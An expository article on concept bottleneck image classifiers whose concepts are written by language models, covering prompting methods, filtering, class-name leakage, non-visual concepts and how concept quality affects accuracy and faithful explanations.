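# Concept sets written by language models for concept bottleneck classifiers, and how their quality affects accuracy and transparency

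## What a concept bottleneck model is and why language models came to write its concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It scores its input on a list of properties that people have words for, such as "black wingtips", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Each short text on the list is a concept, and the list is the model's concept set. Because the label depends only on the scores, a person can see which concepts led to it and overrule a score that is plainly wrong. An ordinary neural network doesn't allow this, because the numbers inside it have no names. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs and found that over 80% of them deal only with images.

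Until 2022, people chose the concepts and marked them on the training images. Since then, a large language model has usually written the concepts from little more than the class names. This made CBMs easy to build for almost any set of images, but it left open whether better concepts make the classifier more accurate and whether explanations that use those concepts accurately describe how the classifier works.

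### Scores, weights and corrections

The idea is older than its name. Around 2009 several groups recognised faces and animals through attributes that people had chosen, but networks trained straight from image to label soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the approach back with modern networks and gave it the form that later work builds on. The prediction is

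ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the image, g turns it into k numbers, one for each concept, and f turns those k numbers into a label. The last part of g, which takes image features from a neural network and produces concept scores, is the concept layer. The function f is the final layer. In most CBMs it is linear: every label has one weight per concept, the model multiplies weights by scores and adds up the products, and the label with the highest total wins.

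Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a CBM whose top concepts include black wingtips and a huge yellow bill for the white pelican, and a black cap for the arctic tern. A simplified model with only these three concepts and two labels could classify a photo of a white pelican. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score for this photo | Weight for white pelican | Weight for arctic tern |
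|---|---|---|---|
| black wingtips | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| huge yellow bill | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| black cap | 0.4 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The total for white pelican is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7. For arctic tern it is 0.45 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.15, so the model predicts "arctic tern". Anyone comparing the photo with the table can find the mistake. The bill is huge and yellow, so its score should be near 1. Changing the score from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the total for white pelican to 2.3 and lowers the total for arctic tern to 0.35, which changes the prediction to "white pelican" without retraining. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention.

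They tested it by simulation, replacing predicted scores with the true values. One task was to grade knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The other task was to name bird species. For this task they corrected concepts in groups, such as all wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

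How well interventions work depends on training. Koh and colleagues fitted f and g in three ways. In independent training, f learned from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learned from the output of a finished g. In joint training, f and g were fitted together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. With independent training, the x-ray model was slightly worse without corrections but better once someone had corrected every concept, presumably because f had trained on the kind of values that a correction supplies. With joint training and a very small λ, the concept scores matched their named concepts less closely, and putting in the true values slightly increased the error.

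Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how the same thing can happen less visibly. If the score for "curved beak" tracks other signs of the species, the final layer learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A person who then inspects the beak and corrects the score gives the layer a number with a different meaning from the one it learned. Their argument implies that corrections become less reliable the less the score matches the concept it is named for, though they did not test interventions.

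### The price of hand-made concepts

Koh and colleagues acknowledged the main drawback of CBMs, which is that someone has to annotate the concepts on the training images. Radiologists had already done this for the knee x-rays. For the birds, they used Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has remained the standard test for CBMs. Wah, Branson and colleagues built it from 11,788 photos of 200 species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). They took 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups from an online tool for identifying birds and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform fill them in for every photo, producing nearly 3.7 million labels. At 312 labels per image, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would need about 400 million.

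Despite all this labour, the labels were noisy. A single worker with no special knowledge of birds labelled each photo, and one worker might mark a belly as red while another marked a similar one as rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crow photos had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. Saralajew and colleagues compared the result with the original labels and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, partly because a species-wide label still applies when the bird's legs or tail are hidden. They also trained classifiers on the original per-photo attributes alone, without the images. The best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas the accuracy reported for CBMs on CUB is commonly above 70%. Noise in the labels accounts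 for part of the gap, and visible gradations that a yes-or-no label cannot record may also contribute. Even so, the most carefully annotated concept set in the field does not by itself explain the accuracy of the models that use it. Some of that accuracy may come from leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class that the concept's words do not express.

The bottleneck also reduced accuracy on CUB, where Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test photos, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the independent and sequential CBMs about 24%. On the x-rays, the CBMs did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. The difference makes sense, since radiologists use those same signs to grade arthritis, while 112 colours and shapes may not capture everything that distinguishes 200 species. In Knab and colleagues' formal condition, the image must add no information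 about the label once the concepts are known. A concept set that doesn't meet this condition either loses accuracy or encourages leakage.

However, the CBMs made fewer errors than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the photos, compared with between 48% and 50% for the CBMs.

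### Scoring any text against any image

The solution to the annotation problem came from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI had not designed for CBMs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. To compare the two, one measures the angle between them. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is

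cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when both point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. CLIP scales all vectors to length one, so the product u · v is already the cosine. With two numbers per vector instead of CLIP's hundreds, an image at (0.6, 0.8) and the text "black wingtips" at (0.8, 0.6) have similarity 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the text "red belly" at (0.8, −0.6) comes out at 0.

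The vectors acquire this property in training. CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N texts, and training raises the cosine of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For image i with vector uᵢ and texts v₁ to v_N, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ],

with τ a number that CLIP also learns. A matching loss runs from texts to images. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every image had to find its own text among more than thirty thousand.

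After that, any text can be used as a detector. Radford and colleagues put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into 80 different phrases, such as "a photo of a big pelican" and "a photo of a small pelican", and averaged the text vectors for each class. They then assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This reached 76.2% accuracy without training on any labelled ImageNet photos, about as well as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million of them. A CBM can score concepts in the same way. Replacing "a photo of a pelican" with "huge yellow bill" turns the cosine into a concept score, and this can be done for any concept that can be put into words.

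The scores are more accurate for some kinds of images than others. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak on satellite images and on detecting tumours in lymph nodes, and more than 10 points worse on flower species than a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A model that learned from web captions is also unlikely to score dermatologists' concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", accurately.

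### The linear probe and the datasets

CLIP also supplied a baseline for accuracy, the linear probe, which is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained directly on the image vectors. It uses no concepts and doesn't explain its predictions, but it shows how accurate a linear classifier can be with those vectors.

The comparison is closer than it may look. If x is the image vector and the rows of a matrix E are the concept vectors, the concept scores are Ex, and a linear final layer with weights W computes W(Ex) = (WE)x. That too is a linear classifier on x. It differs from the probe in that each label's weights must be a mixture of concept vectors, so the gap between the two gives a rough price for going through words. (This holds for CBMs that use CLIP's scores as they are.)

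The same few datasets recur throughout the research.

| Dataset | What the images show | What the model must name |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | common objects, at low resolution | 10 or 100 everyday classes |
| CUB | birds | 200 species |
| ImageNet | objects and animals of all kinds | 1,000 classes |
| Places365 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 365 types of place |
| Flower-102 | flowers | 102 kinds |
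| HAM10000 | skin lesions through a dermatoscope | the diagnosis, or benign against malignant |

The training sets range from about 5,900 photos for CUB to 50,000 for each CIFAR set and over a million for ImageNet and Places365. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that CUB's photos overlap with ImageNet's, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of CUB's test photos.

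### From a knowledge graph to GPT-3

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) made early use of CLIP for this purpose. Its method turns a trained network into a CBM by finding a direction in the network's feature space for each concept, in one of two ways. The first is to fit a linear boundary between images with the concept and images without it, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. These images can come from any dataset, and 50 pairs per concept were enough. The second is to use CLIP's text network to turn the concept's name into a vector, which requires no labelled images.

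The concept names came from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge that links a cat, for example, to whiskers and four legs. For each class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected everything the graph linked to it by one of five relations: what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. For CIFAR-100 this gave 527 concepts and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 52.0% for 170 concepts from an annotated image collection and 70.1% for the linear probe. To close the remaining gap, they added a second classifier that works directly on the image features. It recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it bypasses the concepts and so undermines the transparency they were meant to provide.

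Yang and colleagues raised that objection and also argued that a knowledge graph contains little useful information about 102 kinds of flower or 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, LaBo, prompts GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to describe each class by name. It collects 500 sentences per class, cuts them into short phrases, keeps 50 per class and uses CLIP's similarities as the scores. With all training images, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy over 11 datasets and the linear probe averaged 87.4%. With one training image per class, LaBo reached 63.4% and the linear probe 51.7%. LaBo had an advantage there because its weights are initialized from GPT-3's pairing of concepts with classes.

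*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to write concepts and is not tied to a particular image network. Its method, LF-CBM, asks GPT-3 for a class's most important features, things that commonly appear around it and broader categories it belongs to. It then trains a concept layer on top of an existing network so that the layer's scores follow CLIP's. This produced the first CBM for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts and 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, without using any of the dataset's 312 attributes or their labels. Within about a year, CBMs could be built without concept annotations and with most of the accuracy gap closed.

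Two later methods complete the group that researchers compare most often. LM4CV (Yan and colleagues, 2023) looks for much smaller concept sets. VLG-CBM (Vision-Language-Guided CBM) uses an object detector to mark where each concept appears in the photo.

These methods go through much the same stages. A researcher prompts a language model with the class names. Filters remove phrases that are too long, that repeat one another or that give away the class name, and some methods then select a smaller set that separates the classes well. In a step known as grounding, a vision-language model ties each remaining concept to images and so provides the concept scores. The researcher then trains the final layer, often with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that each label depends on only a few concepts. Bad concepts can survive all these stages. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in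 *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, point out that popular CBMs of this type contain concepts that are irrelevant or that no photo could show, and that these still influence the prediction.

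## How the language model is asked for concepts

A language model asked what an albatross looks like writes a paragraph, but a CBM needs short phrases that don't name the class. The prompt has to ask for phrases of that kind. Mistakes in the prompt are hard to repair, because the filters and selection methods that follow mostly remove concepts. If the language model never mentions the dark patch around a bird's eye, no later step will add it.

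### One class at a time

In LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues used examples to show GPT-3 the format they wanted. Each of the three questions follows two worked examples with answers in short bullet points, and GPT-3 continues in the same style. The examples stay the same for every dataset, so a new dataset doesn't need new ones. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) reused these prompts for a dataset of scenes in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* and printed all three. The table shows part of each worked example.

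| Question | Example answer for a fish | Example answer for a beer glass |
|---|---|---|
| "List the most important features for recognizing something as a …" | goldfish: orange fins; a small mouth; bright orange color | a handle; a sturdy base; clear or translucent color |
| "List the things most commonly seen around a …" | tench: bait; a rod; a pond | a coaster; a lime; a person |
| "Give superclasses for the word …" | tench: animal; vertebrate; fish | object; container; glass |

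When asked for the features of a scuba diver, GPT-3 listed flippers, a wet suit, a diving tank and "a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus". The last phrase is well over the 30-character limit of LF-CBM's length filter.

The three questions produce different kinds of evidence. Asking for important features gives parts of the object itself, such as a goldfish's orange fin. Asking what is seen around the object gives things like a rod and bait, which help to recognise a tench only to the extent that people photograph the fish when they catch it. Asking for a superclass gives "animal", which separates a tench from a beer glass but not from a goldfish. For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues asked only about important features, presumably because its 200 bird species share a superclass and most of their surroundings.

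Each prompt was run twice and the answers were pooled, because GPT-3 doesn't write the same list every time. With three prompts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes produce 6,000 answers. One full set of answers contained 9,087 concepts before filtering, or about nine per class.

Yang and colleagues collected far more text for LaBo, asking GPT-3 for sentences instead of lists. They used five templates to request descriptions of what the class looks like, its appearance, its colour, its pattern and its shape. For a dataset of human actions, where colour and pattern mean little, they used some templates to ask how a person performs the action. Generating 500 sentences for each class took about five minutes and cost about 20 US cents at the time. At that rate, the text for all 200 CUB species cost around $40.

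LaBo splits the sentences into phrases using T5, a smaller language model from Google, which the LaBo team trained further on 500 sentences that people had already divided into concepts. From "The hen is brown and has a white chest", T5 should extract "brown" and "white chest". Splitting can remove context, since "brown" describes a hen in the sentence but as a separate concept applies equally well to a brown table.

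The sentences also tend to contain the class name, which LaBo removes using two rules. If the exact name appears, LaBo replaces it with a general word, so leaves "of the orange dahlia" become leaves "of the flower". If all the words of the name appear in a different order, as in "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake, LaBo deletes the concept. LaBo applies both rules to each concept using the names of all classes in the dataset.

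Class names are kept out of the concepts because CLIP recognises many classes by name. A concept that contains the name lets the classifier rely on that ability, and the explanation then amounts to "it is a carrot cake because it looks like carrot cake". Leaving the names in added surprisingly little accuracy in LaBo's experiments with 16 training images per class. Accuracy rose on all five datasets tested, but by less than two percentage points on each.

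### Asking what sets classes apart

The prompts that LF-CBM and LaBo give GPT-3 don't specify which other classes the classifier has to distinguish. A beak is an important feature of a bird, but it doesn't help tell apart the classes in a dataset of 200 birds. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requests distinguishing features. Its method, LM4CV, uses the question: "What are the useful visual features to distinguish [class] in a photo?" The prompt begins with a worked example that lists seven features of a lemur, including a long tail, large eyes, and clawed hands and feet. It also supplies the opening words of the answer, so GPT-3 only has to continue the list. A variant of the prompt requests features that distinguish the class from others in the dataset, such as other birds or other flowers.

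The phrase "other birds" is still vague. Some datasets group similar classes into families, and for these Yan and colleagues name the whole family in one prompt. CIFAR-100 groups beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales as aquatic mammals, so the prompt lists all five and asks which visual features distinguish them. This steers the language model away from features that all five share.

The drawback is that the concepts are tied to the family rather than to any one animal in it. This isn't a problem for LM4CV, which pools all concepts and then searches the pool for a small set that classifies well. LaBo couldn't use these concepts as they stand, because its method requires a record of which class each concept came from.

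For CUB, Yan and colleagues also tried prompts that don't mention any species. They asked ChatGPT for the body parts that distinguish birds from one another, then for the colours a bird can have, then for the possible shapes of each part. This produced nine parts, ten colours and 44 shapes across those parts. Combining every shape with every colour gave 440 concepts, such as "orange round wings".

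Most methods still give the language model one class name at a time. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) queries it separately for each label. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) does too, but its prompt adds sample images and the class's position in a tree of related classes, which gives the language model some information about the alternative classes.

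### Fixed slots and parts

When GPT-3 lists concepts for each class freely, the lists may cover different attributes, such as the bill of one gull and the legs of another, which leaves no shared attribute to compare. In *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give every class the same attributes to fill in, such as colour, size and beak.

The slots come from LaBo's existing set of GPT-3 phrases. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, goes through the classes one by one and names the attribute behind each phrase, for example "color" for "dark grey". It reuses attributes from earlier classes where it can, so that "nose" and "snout" don't become two slots. It then merges synonyms and removes attributes it judges invisible, and a frequency threshold removes those that few classes have. Finally, GPT-4o fills every empty slot, class by class.

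The indirect method produces 37 slots for CUB and 55 for ImageNet. It seems worthwhile, since an earlier method that asked a language model directly for the list of attributes obtained only seven for CUB. For a dataset of cats and dogs, the earlier method missed the snout, legs and tail.

Slots also allow a different final layer. In most CBMs any concept can count for or against any class, so a classifier can learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle. Zhang and colleagues restrict each class to its own descriptions. The score of class c is

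score(c) = Σⱼ w(c, j) · s(c, j),

where s(c, j) is the similarity between the photo and the text in slot j of class c, and w(c, j) is the weight of that slot. Because slot j means the same thing everywhere, a new class can borrow its weights from classes with similar names. The benefit was modest. On classes without any training images, accuracy averaged 57.5% over nine datasets with borrowed weights and 55.2% with no trained weights at all.

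*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (2026) asks the language model about each part of the object separately. One prompt requests a plain list of visible parts, with a bird as the worked example (body, head, neck, beak, tail, wing, leg, eye). Another requests several visual features of a single part and tells the model not to describe other parts or repeat the part's name. The example is again the lemur, but only its tail, which has a "slender tapering form" and "alternating black-and-white rings". Such phrases mean little without the word "tail", so the concept has to be the pair of part and attribute.

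For 70 of CUB's species, the same paper uses this format to handle concepts that several species share. GPT-5 describes each part of each bird, and species that look alike in that part are then grouped together. The California gull shares a body group ("mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts") with the herring gull and the western gull, but one of its head groups contains the ivory gull instead of those two. The combination of body and head can therefore identify the California gull, so no single concept has to.

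### One albatross, three prompts

The three albatross species in CUB are the black-footed, the Laysan and the sooty. The Laysan has a white head and underparts, while the other two are mostly dark. The table shows what three of the prompts might produce for the Laysan. The outputs for LF-CBM and LM4CV are invented for illustration, and those for the slots come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Prompt | Output |
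|---|---|
| LF-CBM: important features of a Laysan albatross | a large, white body; dark wings; a hooked bill; webbed feet (illustrative) |
| LM4CV: features that distinguish the three albatrosses | dark or white underparts; the colour of the bill; a dark patch around the eye (illustrative) |
| Slots: describe the beak, then the size | beak: "large, yellowish with a hooked tip, well-suited for catching fish"; size: "medium to large seabird" with a certain wingspan |

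The hooked bill and webbed feet in the LF-CBM list fit all three species. Only the white body distinguishes the Laysan albatross, and the list doesn't mark it as the important item.

Every item in the group answer concerns a difference, which is what a classifier needs, but two of them don't specify a trait that would tell the birds apart. "The colour of the bill" doesn't specify a colour, so a photo can't have more or less of it. "Dark or white underparts" covers both alternatives, so it fits all three birds. Real concept sets contain the same fault. LM4CV's selection for CIFAR-10 includes "fur coat of varying colors and patterns", which can separate a cat from a truck but not from a dog.

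The slots make the language model give specific descriptions. The beak gets a colour and a shape, and the black-footed albatross gets a "dark sooty-brown" head to compare with the Laysan's. But the language model must also fill slots in which the species hardly differ. The size texts for the Laysan and the black-footed albatross begin with the same words, and size is among the three most heavily weighted slots for both birds. If two texts are identical, they are equally similar to any photo, so any difference they make to the prediction comes from the weights. The explanation "because of its size" then doesn't help a reader understand why the classifier predicted one albatross rather than the other.

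### What goes wrong

Some mistakes come from ambiguous class names. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3, prompted about the flower "bird of paradise", described a bird. It also described "bishop of Llandaff", a dahlia in the same dataset, as a clergyman. To prevent this, LaBo adds the general type to the name, so that the prompt asks about the "bird of paradise flower". This works when all the classes are of one type, but ImageNet mixes animals, tools and buildings, so no single word fits them all. The prompt could instead include a definition of each class.

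Compound phrases are harder to avoid. The 32 concepts that LM4CV selects for CUB include "grayish brown body with darker wings and tail". CLIP gives the whole phrase a single score, so a middling score does not show whether the body is the wrong colour or the wings are too pale. A person correcting the score has the same trouble, because half of the concept may be right. Other phrases join alternatives, such as "blue, purple, or white flowers with a thistle-like appearance", and fit so many flowers that they explain little. Yan and colleagues' worked example may encourage this, since its list for the lemur includes "black, grey, white, brown, or red-brown". Splitting the phrases solves the problem, but, as with the hen, the pieces lose their connection to the part they described.

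Language models also get facts wrong. GPT-3's concepts for CIFAR-10 included "legs with two toes pointing forward and two toes pointing backwar" (cut off mid-word), which presumably describes a bird. Most birds have three toes in front and one behind, although woodpeckers and parrots do have two of each. LF-CBM's length filter removed the phrase, but none of its filters checks whether a concept is true of the class it came from.

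The worked examples can also attribute a feature of one species to a whole group. One example lists black-and-white rings on a lemur's tail, but most lemurs other than the ring-tailed lemur lack them. LM4CV's combinations of colours and shapes also produce errors such as "green webbed legs", although a bird's webbing is on its feet.

Missing concepts are harder to notice than false ones, but they can do as much damage. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 sometimes omits an important concept, and they suggest that it would work best together with a human expert. In one example, their ImageNet model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because the concept set had nothing to distinguish the two. They also point out that two species may differ in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words, a problem that better prompting can't fully solve.

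Some concepts are true of a class but equally true of others, like the albatross's hooked bill. Per-class prompting routinely produces these, and LaBo's starting weights make them more harmful. If GPT-3's output includes the hooked bill only for the Laysan albatross, the concept starts with a high weight for that species and a low one for the other two albatrosses, even though their bills are also hooked. Training on many images can correct this, but with one image per class, the final layer has little information beyond the starting weights.

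Class names remain in concept sets more often than the removal rules suggest. The 32 bird concepts in LM4CV include "male mallards have a green head, yellow beak and white neck ring", and the mallard is one of the 200 species. Its CIFAR-100 concepts mention kangaroos, which are also a class. One of LaBo's phrases for the pink primrose includes "the common primrose", which neither of its removal rules catches because the word "pink" is missing. The slots of Zhang and colleagues describe the Boeing 727-200 as "a variant of the Boeing 727 series". A photo of the class can score highly on such a text, whatever else the text describes, because CLIP has learned to associate the class name with such photos.

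### How much the language model and the wording matter

LF-CBM and LaBo both use text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from 2022. Some later papers use newer models. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* uses GPT-5 for its bird concepts, and Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o, but they build on LaBo's GPT-3 phrases. In 2026, Uyterlinde and colleagues reused the public LF-CBM concept sets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and ran the old prompts on GPT-3 again for their new dataset. Using the same concepts makes two methods easier to compare, but it also means that current results still depend on a list from a long-outdated language model, including any mistakes in it.

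The LaBo paper tested whether a better language model would help by using four sizes of GPT-3 to write the sentences for ImageNet and keeping the rest of the pipeline the same.

| GPT-3 model | Parameters | Accuracy with 1 image per class | With 16 images per class | With all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 175 billion | 51.1% | 72.6% | 84.0% |
| Curie | 13 billion | 45.8% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
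| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 44.6% | 71.7% | 83.9% |
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 43.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% |

With a single training image per class, accuracy is eight percentage points higher with the largest model's concepts than with the smallest's. A better-informed model probably helps here because LaBo's starting weights matter most when there is so little training data. The linear probe reached 42.3% in the same setting, so the smallest model's text added almost nothing to the image features. The differences vanish when all the training images are used. The final layer then learns from the images which concepts go with which class, apparently about equally well with concepts from a model one-sixtieth the size. All four models are GPT-3 models, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 would help, particularly when training images are scarce.

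Yan and colleagues tested how the prompt affects accuracy by keeping GPT-3 and changing the wording. For each wording, they used LM4CV to select just eight concepts for telling all 200 CUB species apart. Asking for "useful", "helpful" or "distinctive" visual features gave accuracies of 31.7%, 32.7% and 30.4%. They report one figure for each wording, so differences this small could be chance. Asking for "useless" features lowered accuracy to 19.6%. Asking for random visual features, with a prompt that named birds in general and no particular species, lowered it to 5.9%. Guessing would give 0.5%.

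Sensible questions work about equally well, and much better than a deliberately bad one. The limit of eight concepts probably makes the test more sensitive than usual to bad concepts, because each one takes up an eighth of the bottleneck. With several hundred concepts, a classifier that uses random words is nearly as accurate as one that uses GPT-3's concepts.

Another experiment with LM4CV casts doubt on how much the class names in the prompt contribute. It replaced the concepts written for CUB's 200 bird species with concepts GPT-3 had written for the classes of ImageNet, which include dozens of birds but also trucks and teapots. With 32 concepts selected from this pool, LM4CV reached 60.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 60.3% using the pool written for CUB. With 8 or 16 concepts, the results for the two pools were within a percentage point of each other. For this method, at least, GPT-3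 seems to supply a general vocabulary for describing birds. Its knowledge of what a particular species looks like isn't needed, because the search and the final layer learn that from the labelled photos.

The remaining comparisons change the language model and the prompt together, which makes them harder to interpret. On CUB with 32 concepts, ChatGPT's 440 combinations of colour and shape reached 47.5%, against 60.3% for GPT-3's descriptions. The more likely cause is the mechanical combination of parts, colours and shapes, which fills the pool with descriptions of birds that don't exist. ChatGPT itself is probably not the cause, because it reached 67.1% on CIFAR-100, where Yan and colleagues used it with the group prompt, and GPT-3 reached 66.3%.

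Zhang and colleagues report the largest gain from a new concept set. To compare the texts as directly as possible, they trained no weights and classified each photo by its average similarity to the descriptions of each class. Accuracy on CUB was 25.0% with their slots and 16.2% with LaBo's concepts. On a dataset of 101 dishes, it was 75.4% with their slots and 52.2% with LaBo's. CLIP was much more accurate with class names alone than with even the improved descriptions, reaching 63.4% on CUB and 91.0% on the dishes. Part of the advantage over LaBo may come from names that remain in the slots, as with the Boeing 727.

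With 16 training images per class, and with every class free to use every concept, the concepts from the slots averaged 77.2% accuracy over eight datasets and LaBo's concepts averaged 71.7%. When Zhang and colleagues restricted each class to its own concepts, the gap shrank to one point, 70.4% against 69.4%, and LaBo's concepts did better on aircraft and flowers. The larger gap also depends heavily on CIFAR-100, where LaBo's concepts reached only 45.5% in their run. LaBo's original result on CIFAR-100, with the same number of images and the same version of CLIP, was 77.7%, and its original results on the eight datasets average about 80%, higher than the slots achieved. The difference between the two runs of LaBo is bigger than the difference between the two concept sets, so training details may account for much of the apparent benefit of better prompting.

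## Visible properties and descriptive facts

LaBo's top three concepts for the badger include "black-and-white striped fur", and those for the Barbeton daisy include "member of the daisy family". Both phrases are true. The first is a perceptual concept, meaning a property that someone can see in the image, such as a colour, shape, texture or part. The second is a descriptive concept, meaning a statement about the class that need not be visible in any given photo, such as its use, habitat, sound or name.

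Readers of a CBM's explanation will assume that its concepts describe the photo. With descriptive concepts, this assumption can be wrong even when the predicted label is right.

### Where the line runs

A concept can be treated as visible if someone who has never heard of the class could tell from the photo alone whether it applies. Language models write concepts that pass this test, such as stripes, concepts that fail it, such as voices, and many that fall in between. The concepts below come from LaBo and LF-CBM.

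| Concept | Written for | Kind | What a photo could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black-and-white striped fur" | badger | perceptual | the stripes |
| "person tucks their knees up to chest" | long jump | action | the pose, if the picture catches the right moment |
| "hollow trees or stumps" | birds | usual surroundings | a stump, if the bird is near one |
| "used to pound on surfaces" | hammer | function | at most, someone hammering |
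| "member of the daisy family" | Barbeton daisy | superclass | a flower head that a botanist would recognise |
| "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | arctic tern | range | nothing |
| "loud, rasping voice" | birds | sound | at most, an open bill |
| "a Mohs hardness of 10" | birds | measurement | nothing (this is the hardness of diamond) |

Some concepts fall between visible properties and descriptive facts, depending on the photo or the viewer. A stump is easy to see, but it describes where someone took the photo rather than the bird. Shi and colleagues still ask their language model for such surroundings. Superclasses depend on the viewer's knowledge, since anyone can see that a tench is an animal but few people can identify a plant family. Some phrases also combine a visible property with a descriptive fact, as in the badger's "short legs and long body make it an excellent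 digger", which lists two visible properties and then an ability.

Researchers differ on which concepts they count as non-visual. Debole and colleagues divide invalid concepts into irrelevant and non-visual ones, and they list "hollow trees or stumps" as irrelevant. In *V2C-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) label the passionflower concept "found in some parts of Africa" non-visual, but they label a phrase about the flower's fragrance verbose, although a photo can't show a smell either. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) give "loud music" and "location" as non-visual concepts from LF-CBM, though a photo often gives some idea of a location. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) count contextual cues as non-visual, which would include the pond around a tench. The shares of non-visual concepts reported in different papers are therefore not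 comparable.

### When the photo cannot show the concept

CLIP gives every text a similarity score, even a text that doesn't apply to photos, such as "loud, rasping voice". How the classifier uses that score depends on how much the score varies from photo to photo.

If the phrase has the same score c on every photo, it adds a fixed amount, w · c, to the total for a class where its weight is w. In LaBo, any weight on the phrase also leaves less for the visible concepts, because the weights for each class are positive and add up to one.

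Perhaps more often, the score does vary. As an invented example, suppose the phrase scores 0.25 on photos of crows and 0.20 on photos of finches, because web captions that mention harsh calls tend to accompany pictures of large black birds. The final layer can use this difference, and accuracy may well improve. But the concept score measures something like "large and black", and a stuffed crow would score as high as a cawing one. The explanation "crow, because of its loud, rasping voice" then refers to a sound, which nobody can see in a photo. A person can't correct the score either, because the photo doesn't show what the right value would be.

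There is evidence that non-visual descriptions help CLIP and similar models classify images. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024), one of the few papers to compare visual and non-visual descriptions explicitly, reports that non-visual information, such as a habitat in North America, was dominant or contributed significantly in 15 of 19 cases. In four of these, it accounted for almost all of the gain in accuracy. In the other 11, non-visual descriptions improved accuracy considerably when used alone. A classifier can gain accuracy from such descriptions while its explanations become harder to check.

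Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a definition that helps to locate the problem. They call the mapping from image features to concept scores faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept values on the images of the task. A faithful mapping gives

score(x) = E[c | x],

the expected value of concept c given image x. For "loud, rasping voice", this is the probability that the bird in the photo belongs to a species with such a voice. A model could estimate it well by first recognising the species. Its score would then be faithful under the definition, but the explanation would be circular, because the species would be the evidence for the voice and the voice would be the evidence for the species.

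Schmalwasser and colleagues also distinguish random labelling errors from systematic ones. When a vision-language model labels the training images, random errors can cancel out, but systematic errors, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together, make the learned concepts unfaithful. A concept description that no photo can show is likely to cause systematic errors, because the model has to base its score on something else in the image.

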